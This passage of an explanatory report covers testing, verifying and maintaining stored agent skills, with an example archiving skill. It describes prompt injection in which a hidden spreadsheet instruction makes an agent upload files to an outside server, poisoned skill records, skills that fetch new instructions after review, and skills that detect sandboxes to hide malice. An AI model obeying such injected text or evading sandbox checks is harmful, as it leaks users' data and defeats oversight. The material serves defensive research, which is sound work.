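The incidents also show that a tester has to check the sandbox separately from the skill. Before each run, a small program inside the sandbox can try to contact an outside server that the tester controls, read a planted file on the host and write outside the workspace. If any attempt succeeds, the test doesn't start. This check would catch an internet connection left open, but not an unknown flaw in the sandbox.

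## What can be learned by reading a skill's code, and what only by watching it run?

A test run shows what a skill did with one set of inputs on one machine. Reading a skill's code without running it, called static analysis, can cover every input at once and can't damage anything. But what the skill does also depends on the state of the computer, so a tester has to watch it run as well.

### Checks before the first run

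The simplest checks catch ordinary mistakes. A syntax check confirms that the program is valid code. A type check confirms that each value suits the operation that uses it, for example that a function that takes a folder isn't given a number. Neither would catch a version of `export_and_archive` that deletes the originals instead of archiving them.

A checker can catch some dangerous code by searching for a list of commands that the skill has no reason to use, such as one that opens a network connection. This is fast, but a program can often get the same effect from a command that isn't on the list. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *SkillJack* with a list of 16 patterns for blocking an agent's risky actions. They had written the patterns for one system's skills. A second system's skills described the same actions in other words, and 17 of 20 tasks still led to a harmful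 match. Expanding the list to 54 patterns reduced this to four, but the researchers wrote the extra patterns after seeing the failures.

Data-flow analysis follows values through the program. It could show that the archive path in `export_and_archive` comes from a parameter and reaches the command that moves files, or that a debugging line copies access keys into a log. Since a program can have endlessly many different runs, the analyser works with summaries such as "some path inside the source folder". Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, writes E(p) for the effects that program p can have and Ê(p) for the effects that the analyser computes. A sound analyser never misses one, so E(p) ⊆ Ê(p). If D is the set of permitted effects, then

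Ê(p) ⊆ D

proves that p stays within its permissions. If the condition fails, the program may still be harmless, because Ê(p) can include effects that never occur. Metere writes that existing analysers already compute such sets for mainstream scripting languages. That seems optimistic for Python and the shell, since both let a program build new code and run it.

A language model can also review the program and may catch faults that no rule covers, such as the line that accepts an old `march.pdf` as new output. But its judgment may be wrong, and a harmless-sounding description can influence it. Ying and colleagues showed a model samples of 30 skills that they had derived from malicious examples. It flagged 11 when it saw only the code and three when it also saw the names and documentation. A reviewer should probably judge the code before reading the description.

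### Proving that a skill writes only to two folders

A formal proof shows that a program meets a specification for every input the specification allows. Take the version of `export_and_archive` that runs commands. Let S be the source folder, A the archive folder, and W(x) the set of paths that the skill creates, changes or deletes when it starts with input x. The property to prove is that, for every x,

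W(x) ⊆ inside(S) ∪ inside(A).

The proof has three steps:

1. The skill has only three operations that write. It creates a PDF in S, creates a file in A, and deletes a file from S.
2. Each path consists of S or A followed by a single file name from the listing of S, with a new ending for the PDF. A file name can't contain the character that separates folders, and the skill ignores the special name that refers to the folder above. Each path is therefore inside S or A.
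3. Before the first spreadsheet, the skill has written nothing, so the property holds. Each pass through the loop adds only paths of the kind in step 2, so it still holds after any number of spreadsheets.

No number of test runs could establish this for every folder. The proof does, but only under some assumptions.

A skill that writes files may assume that its folders contain no links to other places. If `march.pdf` is a symbolic link, an entry that points to a file elsewhere, writing to it can change that other file. The skill could look for links first, but another program might create one between the check and the write.

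Step 1 also assumes that the office converter, a separate program that the skill calls, writes only the PDF. Office applications also write settings and temporary files elsewhere, so the property as stated is probably false. The tester can limit the claim to the skill's own writes or confine the converter with a sandbox. The proof also assumes that the programming language and the operating system work as documented, and that nobody edits the skill afterwards.

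The property is also much weaker than the skill's postcondition. The run that lost the chart in `june.xlsx` changed only files inside the two folders, so it satisfies the property.

### Why code can't settle which button the skill clicks

The version that uses the office application's menus contains a line such as `click("Export")`. A reader can tell from this line that the program will look for a control with that label and press it, but not whether the control is the intended one. After an update, for example, the same label might belong to a button that exports a different format. In the notation of the section on repeated runs, the target is Bind(a, s), where the code supplies the action a, but the state s exists only when the program runs.

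Proving that a skill works correctly would require an exact description of how the application's windows behave in every state, and office applications don't come with one. Reading the code can still show whether the skill checks the window's title before it clicks and looks for a new PDF afterwards. A recording of a run can show which control received the click, but only for that run.

### What recent projects have proved

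In recent work on formal methods for agents, researchers prove limits on what an agent may do but rarely try to prove that it does its task correctly.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, a system in which the agent writes its actions as Scala code. A capability is a value in the program that grants access to something, such as a folder or a server. The Scala compiler tracks which capabilities each function uses and rejects code that uses one it hasn't received. Secret data comes in a wrapper that accepts only functions without capabilities. Such a function can shorten a secret document, but it can't save the text elsewhere or send it. *LACUNA* (2026) relies on the same kind of check.

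Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, start from a safety rule in ordinary language. A model turns the rule into a policy function p, with a precondition and a postcondition. After some ordinary tests, a verifier called Nagini tries to prove

{C_pre} p {C_post},

which means that if C_pre holds when p starts, C_post holds when it finishes. If the proof fails, the model revises the function or the conditions. The finished policy then checks every action the agent proposes. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, use a similar process to write rules in Cedar, a language for access policies.

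| Work | Specified | Proved | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odersky and colleagues | Secret data doesn't reach an unauthorised destination | Accepted code uses only the capabilities it received | The compiler, the runtime and a library of about 1,000 lines are correct |
| Miculicich and colleagues | Safety conditions for the agent's actions | The policy function meets those conditions | The conditions match what the user meant, and the policy receives the right facts |
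| Metere | A skill uses only the capabilities it declares | The script's computed effects are all on the declared list | The analyser misses no effect, and the agent's software can intercept every tool call |

Some of these assumptions are hard to meet. In VeriGuard, a language model reads the agent's data and fills in the policy's arguments, and nothing proves that it does this correctly. If the model extracts the wrong folder from a request, a proven policy can allow an action that it should have blocked.

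TACIT's guarantee doesn't extend to external programs. For `export_and_archive`, it would cover the skill's own code but not the office converter, which would need a sandbox. TACIT also checks at run time, not during compilation, whether a path is inside the permitted folder. Odersky and colleagues say that their method doesn't address wrong results.

Within those limits, TACIT worked well. The researchers tried to extract secret data from two models through hidden instructions or direct requests, in 131 trials per model. Neither model leaked anything with the wrapper, but without it Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked data in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The restrictions had little effect on ordinary work. MiniMax solved 41.7% of the problems in a programming benchmark with TACIT and 43.3% with normal tools, and all three models tested on customer-service tasks did slightly better with TACIT.

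Proofs about the program itself are harder, even for small programs. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) had Claude write proofs for a doubly linked list, in which each item points to the next and the previous one. The verifier eventually accepted 45 functions with no errors, but the proofs still contained 11 "assume" statements, which make the verifier accept a claim without proof. An earlier version had 75. The work took hours of model reasoning, and a person had to point out what the model had left out. Anyone who receives a "verified" skill should ask for the list of assumptions as well as the verdict.

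### Recording what a skill does

During a run, a tester can record which files the skill opens, which programs it starts and which network addresses it contacts. For the command version of `export_and_archive`, the record should contain activity in the two folders, the converter running, and no network connections. An upload to an unknown server would be easy to notice in the record, regardless of the skill's description.

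A skill that reads a password and then contacts a server is harder to judge, because it might be logging in to the user's mail account or stealing the password. Taint tracking helps to distinguish the two by marking sensitive data when a program reads it and following the mark wherever the data goes.

Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloak and Detonate*, combine recording and taint tracking in SkillDetonate, a system that runs a suspicious skill in a sandbox to find out whether it is malicious. They built it after finding that scanners that inspect skills at installation are unreliable against disguised ones. SkillDetonate gives the skill to an ordinary agent inside a Linux container and works in four steps:

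1. It controls what the skill can read. The skill's own files are available as usual. If the skill asks for a sensitive file, such as a login key, it gets a unique marker in place of the contents. Other files outside the skill's folder appear not to exist.
2. It watches for new instructions. Some skills write further instructions while they run. SkillDetonate gives these to the same agent to carry out, so that it can observe their effects too.
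3. It follows the data. If a process reads marked data, every file it writes afterwards also counts as marked, even if the process compressed or encrypted the contents. The language model sees only the marker, so if the marker appears in a later command, the data must have come from the sensitive file.
4. It applies two rules. Marked data must not go to a network address outside a trusted list. The skill must also not write outside permitted folders or run programs from untrusted sources.

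Following the data through files and processes matters because a password can't be recognized from its bytes alone once a program has encrypted it. Tracking data through the model is also useful, because ordinary monitoring tools can't detect whether a sentence the model writes contains something it read earlier.

### How well SkillDetonate works

Ji and colleagues tested skills from SkillJect, a benchmark of artificial attacks, and from a collection of real malicious skills. They tested each skill in its original form and in two disguised forms, and also tested the benchmark attacks in a third disguise that other researchers had developed.

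| Form | Benchmark attacks detected (150 skills) | Real malicious skills detected (622 skills) | Harmless skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% | 87.6% | 2% |
| First disguise | 96.7% | 83.8% | 4% |
| Second disguise | 95.3% | 90.5% | 0% |
| Independent disguise | 89.3% | Not tested | Not tested |

Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* reports rates of 97% on the benchmark, about 2% for false alarms and 87% on real skills. These figures match the paper's, but each needs a qualification.

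The 97% is the average for the first three forms, rounded from 96.7%. It falls to 94.8% when the independent disguise is included. SkillDetonate's false-alarm rate is based on its flagging three of 150 harmless samples, which were apparently 50 skills in three forms each. If the samples are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 0.4% to 5.7%.

The 87% leaves out 81 of the 703 real skills in the collection because the researchers couldn't reproduce their effects in a single Linux sandbox. If those 81 counted as missed, the rate for undisguised skills would be about 78%.

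Most misses happened because the agent read a malicious instruction but didn't follow it, so there was no attack to record. The detection rate therefore depends on the agent in the sandbox. A cautious agent might ignore an instruction that a more obedient agent would later follow on the user's computer. Other attacks needed a server that no longer existed or an account the sandbox didn't have, and a few runs exceeded the 15-minute limit. Ji and colleagues also warn that a skill could try to recognise the sandbox and do nothing malicious there. They suggest more realistic sandboxes and repeated runs with differently worded requests.

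With taint tracking removed, SkillDetonate still detected 95.8% of benchmark attacks, but false alarms rose from 2% to 16%. Removing step 2 reduced detection of the second disguise from 95.3% to 30.0%.

SkillDetonate takes about two and a half minutes to test a skill, which is reasonable for a check before installation. But it checks only whether the skill is safe, not whether it works correctly. It would probably catch `export_and_archive` sending a login key to a stranger. If the skill lost the chart in `june.xlsx`, though, SkillDetonate would still report it as safe, because the skill had written to a permitted folder and sent nothing.

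### How common malicious skills are

Snyk, a company that sells security products, examined 3,984 public skills in early 2026. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76 of them (1.9%) were malicious. These skills stole passwords, installed backdoors or sent out private data, and at least eight were still available when the study was published. Snyk found at least one problem it rates as critical in 534 skills (13.4%), though such a problem doesn't mean that the skill's author intended harm.

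Snyk recommends its own scanner, but its results can't show how many attacks the scanner misses. People reviewed the skills that the scanner had flagged, so the 76 include only attacks it had found, and the true number could be higher.

If 1.9% of public skills are malicious, most of a screening tool's warnings can be false even when it rarely flags harmless skills. Suppose a tool detects 87% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless skills. Out of 1,000 public skills, it would flag about 17 of the 19 malicious ones and 20 harmless ones. About one in 400 of the skills that pass would be malicious, compared with one in 52 before screening.

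A single inspection may not be enough. In one of Snyk's examples, a skill for the website Moltbook has the agent check for updates every time it runs and download new instructions from the site, so whoever controls the site can change what the skill does after a reviewer has approved it. About 2.9% of the skills on ClawHub, the larger collection that Snyk scanned, depended on outside material that a reviewer couldn't verify, as did 21% of the confirmed malicious skills.

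Snyk also found that 91% of the malicious skills used prompt injection, text that an agent wrongly obeys as an instruction. An agent that writes its own skills avoids malicious authors, but it can still encounter prompt injection in other text it reads.

### How a hidden instruction can become a skill

Suppose an agent is archiving a folder for the first time, and one spreadsheet contains an instruction to also send every export to a certain "backup" server. The agent obeys and uploads the PDFs. The folder and the archive look as they should, so the verifier passes the run. The agent then saves the run as a skill, `export_and_archive`, which includes the upload. A month later it uses the skill on the payroll folder, which contains no malicious text, and uploads the payroll to the same server. Deleting the original spreadsheet would not prevent this, because the upload is now part of the skill's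 code.

Ying and colleagues at Tencent tested this process with two systems that turn records of past tasks into skills. They wrote 65 records in which a harmful action looked like a normal part of the job. One system, SkillX, produced 264 skills from them. A language model flagged 98.5% of the original records as malicious but only 11.4% of the resulting skills.

The drop probably overstates how hard the harm was to detect in the skills, because each record produced about four skills and some may have contained no harmful action. If only one in four contained one, even a perfect judge would have flagged just 25% of the skills. The result still shows that a safety check on the record can't replace a check on the finished skill.

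The researchers then tested whether the harm persisted after they deleted the original records that caused it. Across 25 tasks, the number of times the agent's search selected a skill that their detectors flagged as harmful fell from ten before the deletion to eight after it. The test stopped once the search had selected a skill, and the agent carried out no harmful actions. All of the results also come from one model, DeepSeek-v4-flash.

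Other systems look for patterns across many records, which makes a single malicious one less dangerous. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, added one to three malicious records to batches of 30. In one set of trials, a single record put the harmful instruction into the skill 5 times out of 25, two records did so 21 times, and three did so every time. Across six models, three records succeeded in 546 of 600 trials with one system, SkillClaw, and in 369 of 600 with another, Trace2Skill.

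These skills were written instructions for working with spreadsheets. The researchers checked only whether the harmful text appeared in them, and did not turn on SkillClaw's optional quality checks. But agents such as PreAct write a program from a single successful run, so they lack even the protection of requiring a repeated pattern.

A skill can also become harmful without any malicious instruction. *SkillPoison* (2026) describes attacks that use only valid, successful runs, arranged so that the agent stores an action without the conditions that make it appropriate. For example, a user might allow an agent to delete the original files in a folder because they are backed up. If the stored skill deletes originals without checking for a backup, it will also delete them in folders that have none.

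### Catching a poisoned skill before admission

Chen and colleagues suggest tracing each new instruction back to the records it came from. In a small trial, their filter required support from at least three users whose records weren't too similar. It blocked all 25 poisoned skills and accepted the one harmless example they tried. One example is far too few to estimate how often the filter would reject useful skills, and the method can't help an agent that has only one user.

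Ying and colleagues compared a review of new skills with a monitor that blocked risky actions. On 15 tasks, one harmful match remained with the review, none with the monitor, and two with both. The researchers think the review removed some skills, which led the agent to choose others that the monitor didn't recognise. Fifteen tasks are too few to show that two defences are worse than one, but a tester should check each defence alone and both together. According to *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026), an attacker can also exploit a defence that learns from past attacks, by using a real attack to teach it a rule so broad that it blocks legitimate work.

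For a stored program, a clean test run can provide more direct evidence. The tester runs the program in a sandbox on new practice files that contain no instructions and records every attempt to use the network. If it tries to upload anything, the upload must come from the program itself. The command version of `export_and_archive` has no reason to contact any server, so one attempt is enough to reject it. A skill that sends email is harder to judge because a message to an attacker looks much like a legitimate one. Its postcondition would have to list every permitted recipient.

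## How is a skill kept valid after it enters the library?

Admission tests show how a skill behaved with the software, settings and data of that day. When these change, the skill can stop working even though nobody has edited it. This loss of validity is called drift. The tests can also become outdated because an agent uses the skill in new ways or someone edits it. `export_and_archive` could run into trouble in several ways:

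- An update changes the office converter's default, so it exports only the first sheet of each workbook. All the PDFs still exist.
- The user sets the application to protect new PDFs with a password. The exports are correct, but the verifier can't open them to check their text.
- The agent runs the skill on 4,000 spreadsheets on a network drive, after tests with a few dozen on a local disk.
- Someone edits the skill to sort the originals into a subfolder for each year. Another skill, `monthly_report`, calls it and then emails the files at the top level of the archive. `export_and_archive` passes its own tests, but `monthly_report` finds nothing to send.

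Even a small risk of breaking adds up across a library. If each skill has a 2% chance of breaking each month, about 22 out of 100 will break within a year (1 − 0.98¹²).

### When checks take place

*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Yubo Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, classifies verification by the form of the verifier, when the check happens, and the rule for admitting a skill. A check can happen when the agent writes a skill, when it uses the skill, or during library maintenance.

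| Form of verifier | Time of check | Rule for admission | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests or trial runs | Writing | Must pass | High |
| Language model as judge | Writing, maintenance | Must pass, or compare well with existing skills on several criteria | Medium |
| Vote among several judges | Writing, maintenance | Starts on trial, promoted after enough use | Medium |
| Audit of the links between skills | Writing, maintenance | Library must remain consistent | Medium |
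| Comparison with recent results | Writing, maintenance | Reverted if success drops too far | Medium |
| Usefulness in practice | Use | Removed if it helps too little | Low |
| Security review | Writing, use | Suspicious skills quarantined or reviewed | Medium |

Trial runs are among the most precise of these checks, but the table lists them only at the time a skill is written. A system that never repeats them could miss drift entirely. The table's categories are approximate. For example, Yubo Li lists Voyager under tests and trial runs, although a language model gave Voyager's final verdict.

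Some systems use staged admission, in which a skill's status can change after it enters the library. For `export_and_archive`, the stages could work like this:

- **Tentative:** the agent may use the skill, but only on folders with a backup.
- **Promoted:** the skill has passed enough tests and real uses to run with the normal checks.
- **Demoted:** a promoted skill becomes tentative again after failures.
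- **Quarantined:** the skill stays in storage for inspection, but the agent can't retrieve it.
- **Rolled back:** the previous version replaces the current one.

Rolling back a skill can undo a bad edit, but it rarely helps after an application update, because the previous version was also written for the old application.

### Skill-V: revising a skill when its contract is wrong

*Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that uses the results of each task to look for errors in its skills. The skills are strategies in ordinary language, so the paper provides only indirect evidence about stored programs. Each skill has a contract with four parts: its purpose and scope, its procedure, a set of checks, and version numbers. The checks cover required steps, forbidden actions, preconditions and postconditions. They use only the task, the agent's actions and what it observed,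 so an action that the agent planned but never took can't satisfy them.

The library is revised during training in six steps:

1. The agent attempts a task with the skills it has retrieved, and the environment reports success or failure.
2. A program calculates the weighted share of checks that the run satisfied, across all applicable skills. The run passes if this share is at least 70% and it violated no mandatory check.
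3. The program compares this verdict with the actual outcome. If the contracts passed a failed run, they may be too permissive. If they failed a successful run, they may be too strict.
4. A language model proposes a revision that keeps the skill's purpose.
5. The program tests the revision on stored runs. The revision must not increase the share of wrong verdicts or the share of successful runs that it fails. It also must not reduce balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successful runs and on failed runs. If it changes a mandatory check, at least one of these measures must improve.
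6. If the revision passes, it becomes the new version. Otherwise the old one stays.

A language model can also propose new skills after failures. The agent can use these immediately, before they have any checks.

One skill was meant to stop the agent from searching the same places repeatedly. Its contract treated two identical actions in a row as a loop, but a successful run contained two in a row, so the library raised the limit to three. The new version still failed two-thirds of the successful stored runs, but the library accepted it because it was better than the old one. The acceptance rule can therefore prevent a contract from getting worse on known runs, but it doesn't ensure that the contract is good.

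Ma and colleagues tested Skill-V on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Neither is a desktop environment. The methods in the table all train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model.

| Method | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, training without stored skills | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| SkillRL | 89.9% | 72.7% |
| RetroAgent | 94.9% | 82.3% |
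| Skill1 | 97.5% | 82.9% |
| Skill-V | 95.3% | 85.9% |

Skill-V's success rates match 61 out of 64 and 110 out of 128, where 64 and 128 are the sizes of the validation batches. If the tests were also those sizes, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 87% to 98% and 79% to 91%, so Skill-V's differences from Skill1 could be due to chance. Skill-V did use a much smaller library on ALFWorld (205 entries, compared with 5,000 for Skill1), although an entry may not mean the same thing in both systems.

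The researchers also removed parts of Skill-V and measured success on ALFWorld:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full Skill-V | 95.3% |
| Without a language model judging whether skills apply | 89.1% |
| Without the test on stored runs | 75.0% |
| With a fixed library | 73.4% |
| With skills chosen only by similarity to the task | 71.9% |
| With new skills but no revisions | 68.8% |
| With new skills and revisions based only on failed runs | 67.2% |

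Without the test on stored runs, the library accepted 46 revisions, nine of which made at least one measure worse. The full system accepted only ten. It is surprising that so few revisions would account for a 20-point difference. Each version was apparently trained only once, and results can vary between training runs.

A more controlled comparison kept the trained model the same and changed only its library. The model succeeded 78.6% of the time without skills, 89.0% with the initial library and 95.3% with the final one. The changes to the library therefore raised the success rate by about six percentage points, but this includes the effect of new skills as well as revisions.

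Skill-V's reliance on old runs could cause problems after a software update. If an update renames the "Export" button to "Save as PDF", a corrected check that looks for the new name would fail the old successful runs, so the library would reject the correction. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that old runs can mislead if the environment changes, and suggest giving them less weight over time. A library for desktop skills could also record the application's version with each run and test revisions only on runs from the current version.

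### Programmatic Skill Networks: finding the skill that failed

*Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (Shi, Yuan and Liu, 2026) describes a system in which skills are stored programs that call one another. The system keeps a graph of which skills call which. During a task, it records every skill that runs, the state before and after, and whether the skill succeeded.

If the task fails, a language model starts with the main skill and works down through the skills it called to find which ones contributed to the failure. The system then repairs those skills from the bottom up, fixing each one before the skills that depend on it. It doesn't change skills that didn't run.

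In one Minecraft example, `ensureRawIronAndFuel` called `ensureFuel` and then continued without enough fuel. The system repaired both skills, so `ensureFuel` now reports an error if there isn't enough fuel, and `ensureRawIronAndFuel` counts the coal and charcoal itself before continuing. Repairing only one would have left a faulty assumption in the other.

A failure doesn't always lead to an edit, because constant changes could damage a reliable skill. Each skill has a score V, which is its success rate minus a penalty for having few runs. The probability of an update is

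P(update) = 0.9 × σ(5 × (0.6 − V)) + 0.1,

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). This is about 96% for a score of 0, 55% for 0.6 and 21% for a score close to 1. On a desktop, this rule could delay a necessary repair, because a skill that an update has just broken might still have a high score from the old version. The score would need to be reset after such an update.

The system also reorganises the library, for example by merging duplicate skills. It then checks three recent tasks that involve the affected skills, and undoes the change if their success rate has dropped by more than 20%. With one attempt per task, one new failure is enough to undo the change. But if the change made a skill fail 10% of the time, there would still be a 73% chance (0.9³) that all three tasks succeed and the change is kept.

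Using GPT-5-mini, Shi and colleagues' system made a diamond tool in Minecraft in all six runs, while Voyager with the same model did so in two of six. Without its repair mechanism, the system failed in all three runs. The researchers also retested earlier tasks as the agent learned new ones. Their system mostly kept its earlier skills, while Voyager's success on old tasks fell quickly. They used one version of Minecraft throughout, so they didn't test how well the method handles software updates.

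### Audited Skill-Graph: keeping evidence that others can replay

A skill's record is more useful if someone can repeat the tests behind it. Huang and Huang (2025), in *Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs*, propose a library that promotes a skill only with evidence that others can replay:

1. A program extracts a skill from a successful run and gives it a precondition and a postcondition.
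2. A separate verifier runs the skill on tasks that weren't used to create it, including some under altered conditions.
3. The verifier saves the inputs, the outputs or their hashes, the test results, and the versions of the verifier, tools and test environment.
4. The skill enters the library only if it passes.
5. The verifier repeats the tests periodically or when the agent's model changes.

The hashes can reveal whether someone has changed the evidence, but only if the agent can't write to where the evidence is stored. Otherwise, the agent could replace both a file and its hash.

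Huang and Huang provide a small demonstration program and a plan for evaluating the design, but no benchmark results. Each skill in the demonstration makes a single tool call with an exact correct answer, which is much simpler than a desktop task. Huang and Huang also warn that saved evidence may contain sensitive data. If `export_and_archive` ran on a payroll folder, for example, its evidence could include people's salaries.

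Average results can hide damage from an edit. If five tasks start working and five others stop, the average stays the same. *GraphSkillAA* (2026), a related system, sorts tasks into those that improved, got worse, kept failing or kept succeeding. It also uses two checkpoints to decide whether to accept changes to the library.

### A maintenance procedure for `export_and_archive`

The three designs suggest a procedure for a desktop skill, though none of them was tested on a desktop. For the version of `export_and_archive` that runs commands, the library would store:

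- the program's hash, its version number and a copy of the previous version
- the tests, practice files and results
- the versions of the operating system, office application and Python used in the tests
- the account type, permissions and export settings
- the tested range, such as up to 200 spreadsheets on a local disk
- the skills that it calls and the skills that call it.

Before each use, a small program compares the current computer and folder with this record. It also checks that both folders are writable and the disk has enough space, and records the hash of each spreadsheet. If a version has changed or the folder is outside the tested range, the skill becomes tentative until it passes a retest.

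After each use, the verifier checks that every PDF is new, opens correctly and contains text from every sheet. It compares the archived originals with their hashes and logs the result with the current software versions. A backup remains until these checks are complete.

Certain events require a retest, even if the skill seems to be working:

| Event | Retest |
|---|---|
| New version of the operating system, office application or Python | All tests, in a sandbox |
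| Changed permissions or export settings | Tests that depend on them |
| Use outside the tested range | New tests for those conditions |
| Edit to the skill | All of its tests, then those of every skill that depends on it |
| Change to the verifier | Known good and known bad results |
| 90 days without a retest | A short set of tests |

A skill can depend on `export_and_archive` indirectly. If `year_end` calls `monthly_report`, which calls `export_and_archive`, an edit to `export_and_archive` requires retesting both `monthly_report` and `year_end`. The library can keep the old version available to them until they pass with the new one.

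The demotion rule depends on the type of failure. If the skill damages a file or contacts an unexpected server, the library quarantines it and suspends every skill that depends on it. If the skill stops with an error and leaves all files intact, the library demotes it after the second such failure in a block of 20 uses. In one block, a skill that is 99% reliable would have about a 2% chance of being demoted, compared with 26% for one that is 95% reliable and 93% for one that is 80% reliable.

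After a demotion, someone has to find out what changed. The library can roll back a recent edit if that was the cause, but a software update means the skill needs a repair. In either case, the skill has to pass the full set of tests again before promotion.

### What maintenance costs

Supporting a claim of 95% reliability takes 59 test runs per skill, so testing all 478 skills in Microsoft's CUA-Skill library would take 28,202 runs. At one minute each, that is about 470 hours on one machine, or just under five hours on 100 virtual machines. Repeating these runs after every update would take a lot of machine time.

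A retest with fewer runs is faster but can miss occasional failures. Five runs will reveal that a skill no longer works at all, but a skill that fails 10% of the time after an update will still pass all five runs 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The library could run every skill five times after an update and reserve the full set of runs for skills that can delete files or send messages.

Removing skills reduces the amount of testing needed. It also reduces clutter, a separate problem from drift, which can help the agent find the right skill. In one experiment that Yubo Li cites, an agent chose the correct skill 96% to 98% of the time from a library of 16 to 32 skills, but only 64% of the time from 256. In another, researchers stopped AutoRefine, a skill-learning system, from merging and deleting skills. Its library grew to 4.5 times the size, and its success rate on travel-planning tasks fell from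 35.6% to 31.1%.

### When to write fresh code instead

An agent can also write a new program for each task and delete it afterwards. Suppose a fresh solution costs F, running the stored skill costs S, and a retest costs M. If the agent uses the skill n times between retests, keeping it saves money when

n × (F − S) > M.

Based on PreAct's results from the first section, if F is 1, S is about 0.1 (on the web) and M is about 2.17 (on the desktop). The skill would then make up for its retest after three uses. It would need seven uses to make up for 59 test runs at 0.1 each. These estimates are rough because they mix web and desktop results and leave out damage from failures.

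Fresh code is therefore often better for a rare task or for an application that changes more often than the agent uses the skill. It also suits tasks where results are easy to check and mistakes are easy to undo, such as drawing a chart from a copy of some data. The risk is that every run executes an untested program. In a Minecraft comparison by Shi and colleagues, an agent with 183 skills written by people completed all six goals on the first attempt. Their own agent, which wrote its skills from scratch, completed 67% on the first and needed up to three attempts for the rest.

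Stronger models might have less need for stored skills, because they are more likely to write a correct program without help. Results from SWE-Skills-Bench, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, provide some support for this. According to Yubo Li's survey, 49 public skills raised the average success rate by only 1.2%, and 39 of them made no difference. Several other studies in the survey found larger relative gains for weaker models. Li considers this pattern tentative because the studies used different software and measured gains differently.

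Other results suggest the opposite. With CUA-Skill's library, GPT-5 gained more percentage points on WindowsAgentArena than either of the two weaker models tested. In Shi and colleagues' tests, about 40% of the skills written by the stronger model were called by more than one other skill, compared with 15% for the weaker model, although the 40% figure comes from a single run. A stronger model may be better at choosing and combining skills as well as writing them.

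On SkillFlow-Bench, where agents write and revise skills over a series of tasks, the effect of skills varied considerably even among capable models. Yubo Li reports that Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 62.7% to 71.1% with skills, while GPT-5.3 Codex did six points worse. Kimi K2.5 gained only 0.6 points, though it used skills in about two-thirds of cases. The models ran in different agent software, so the results don't isolate the effect of the model.

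Even as models improve, there is still reason to keep stored programs. A user can review a stored program once before giving it standing permission, whereas they would have to review each newly written program. An agent that does write new code each time can still store the postcondition, the practice spreadsheets and the checks, and use them to test each program in a sandbox before running it on real files.
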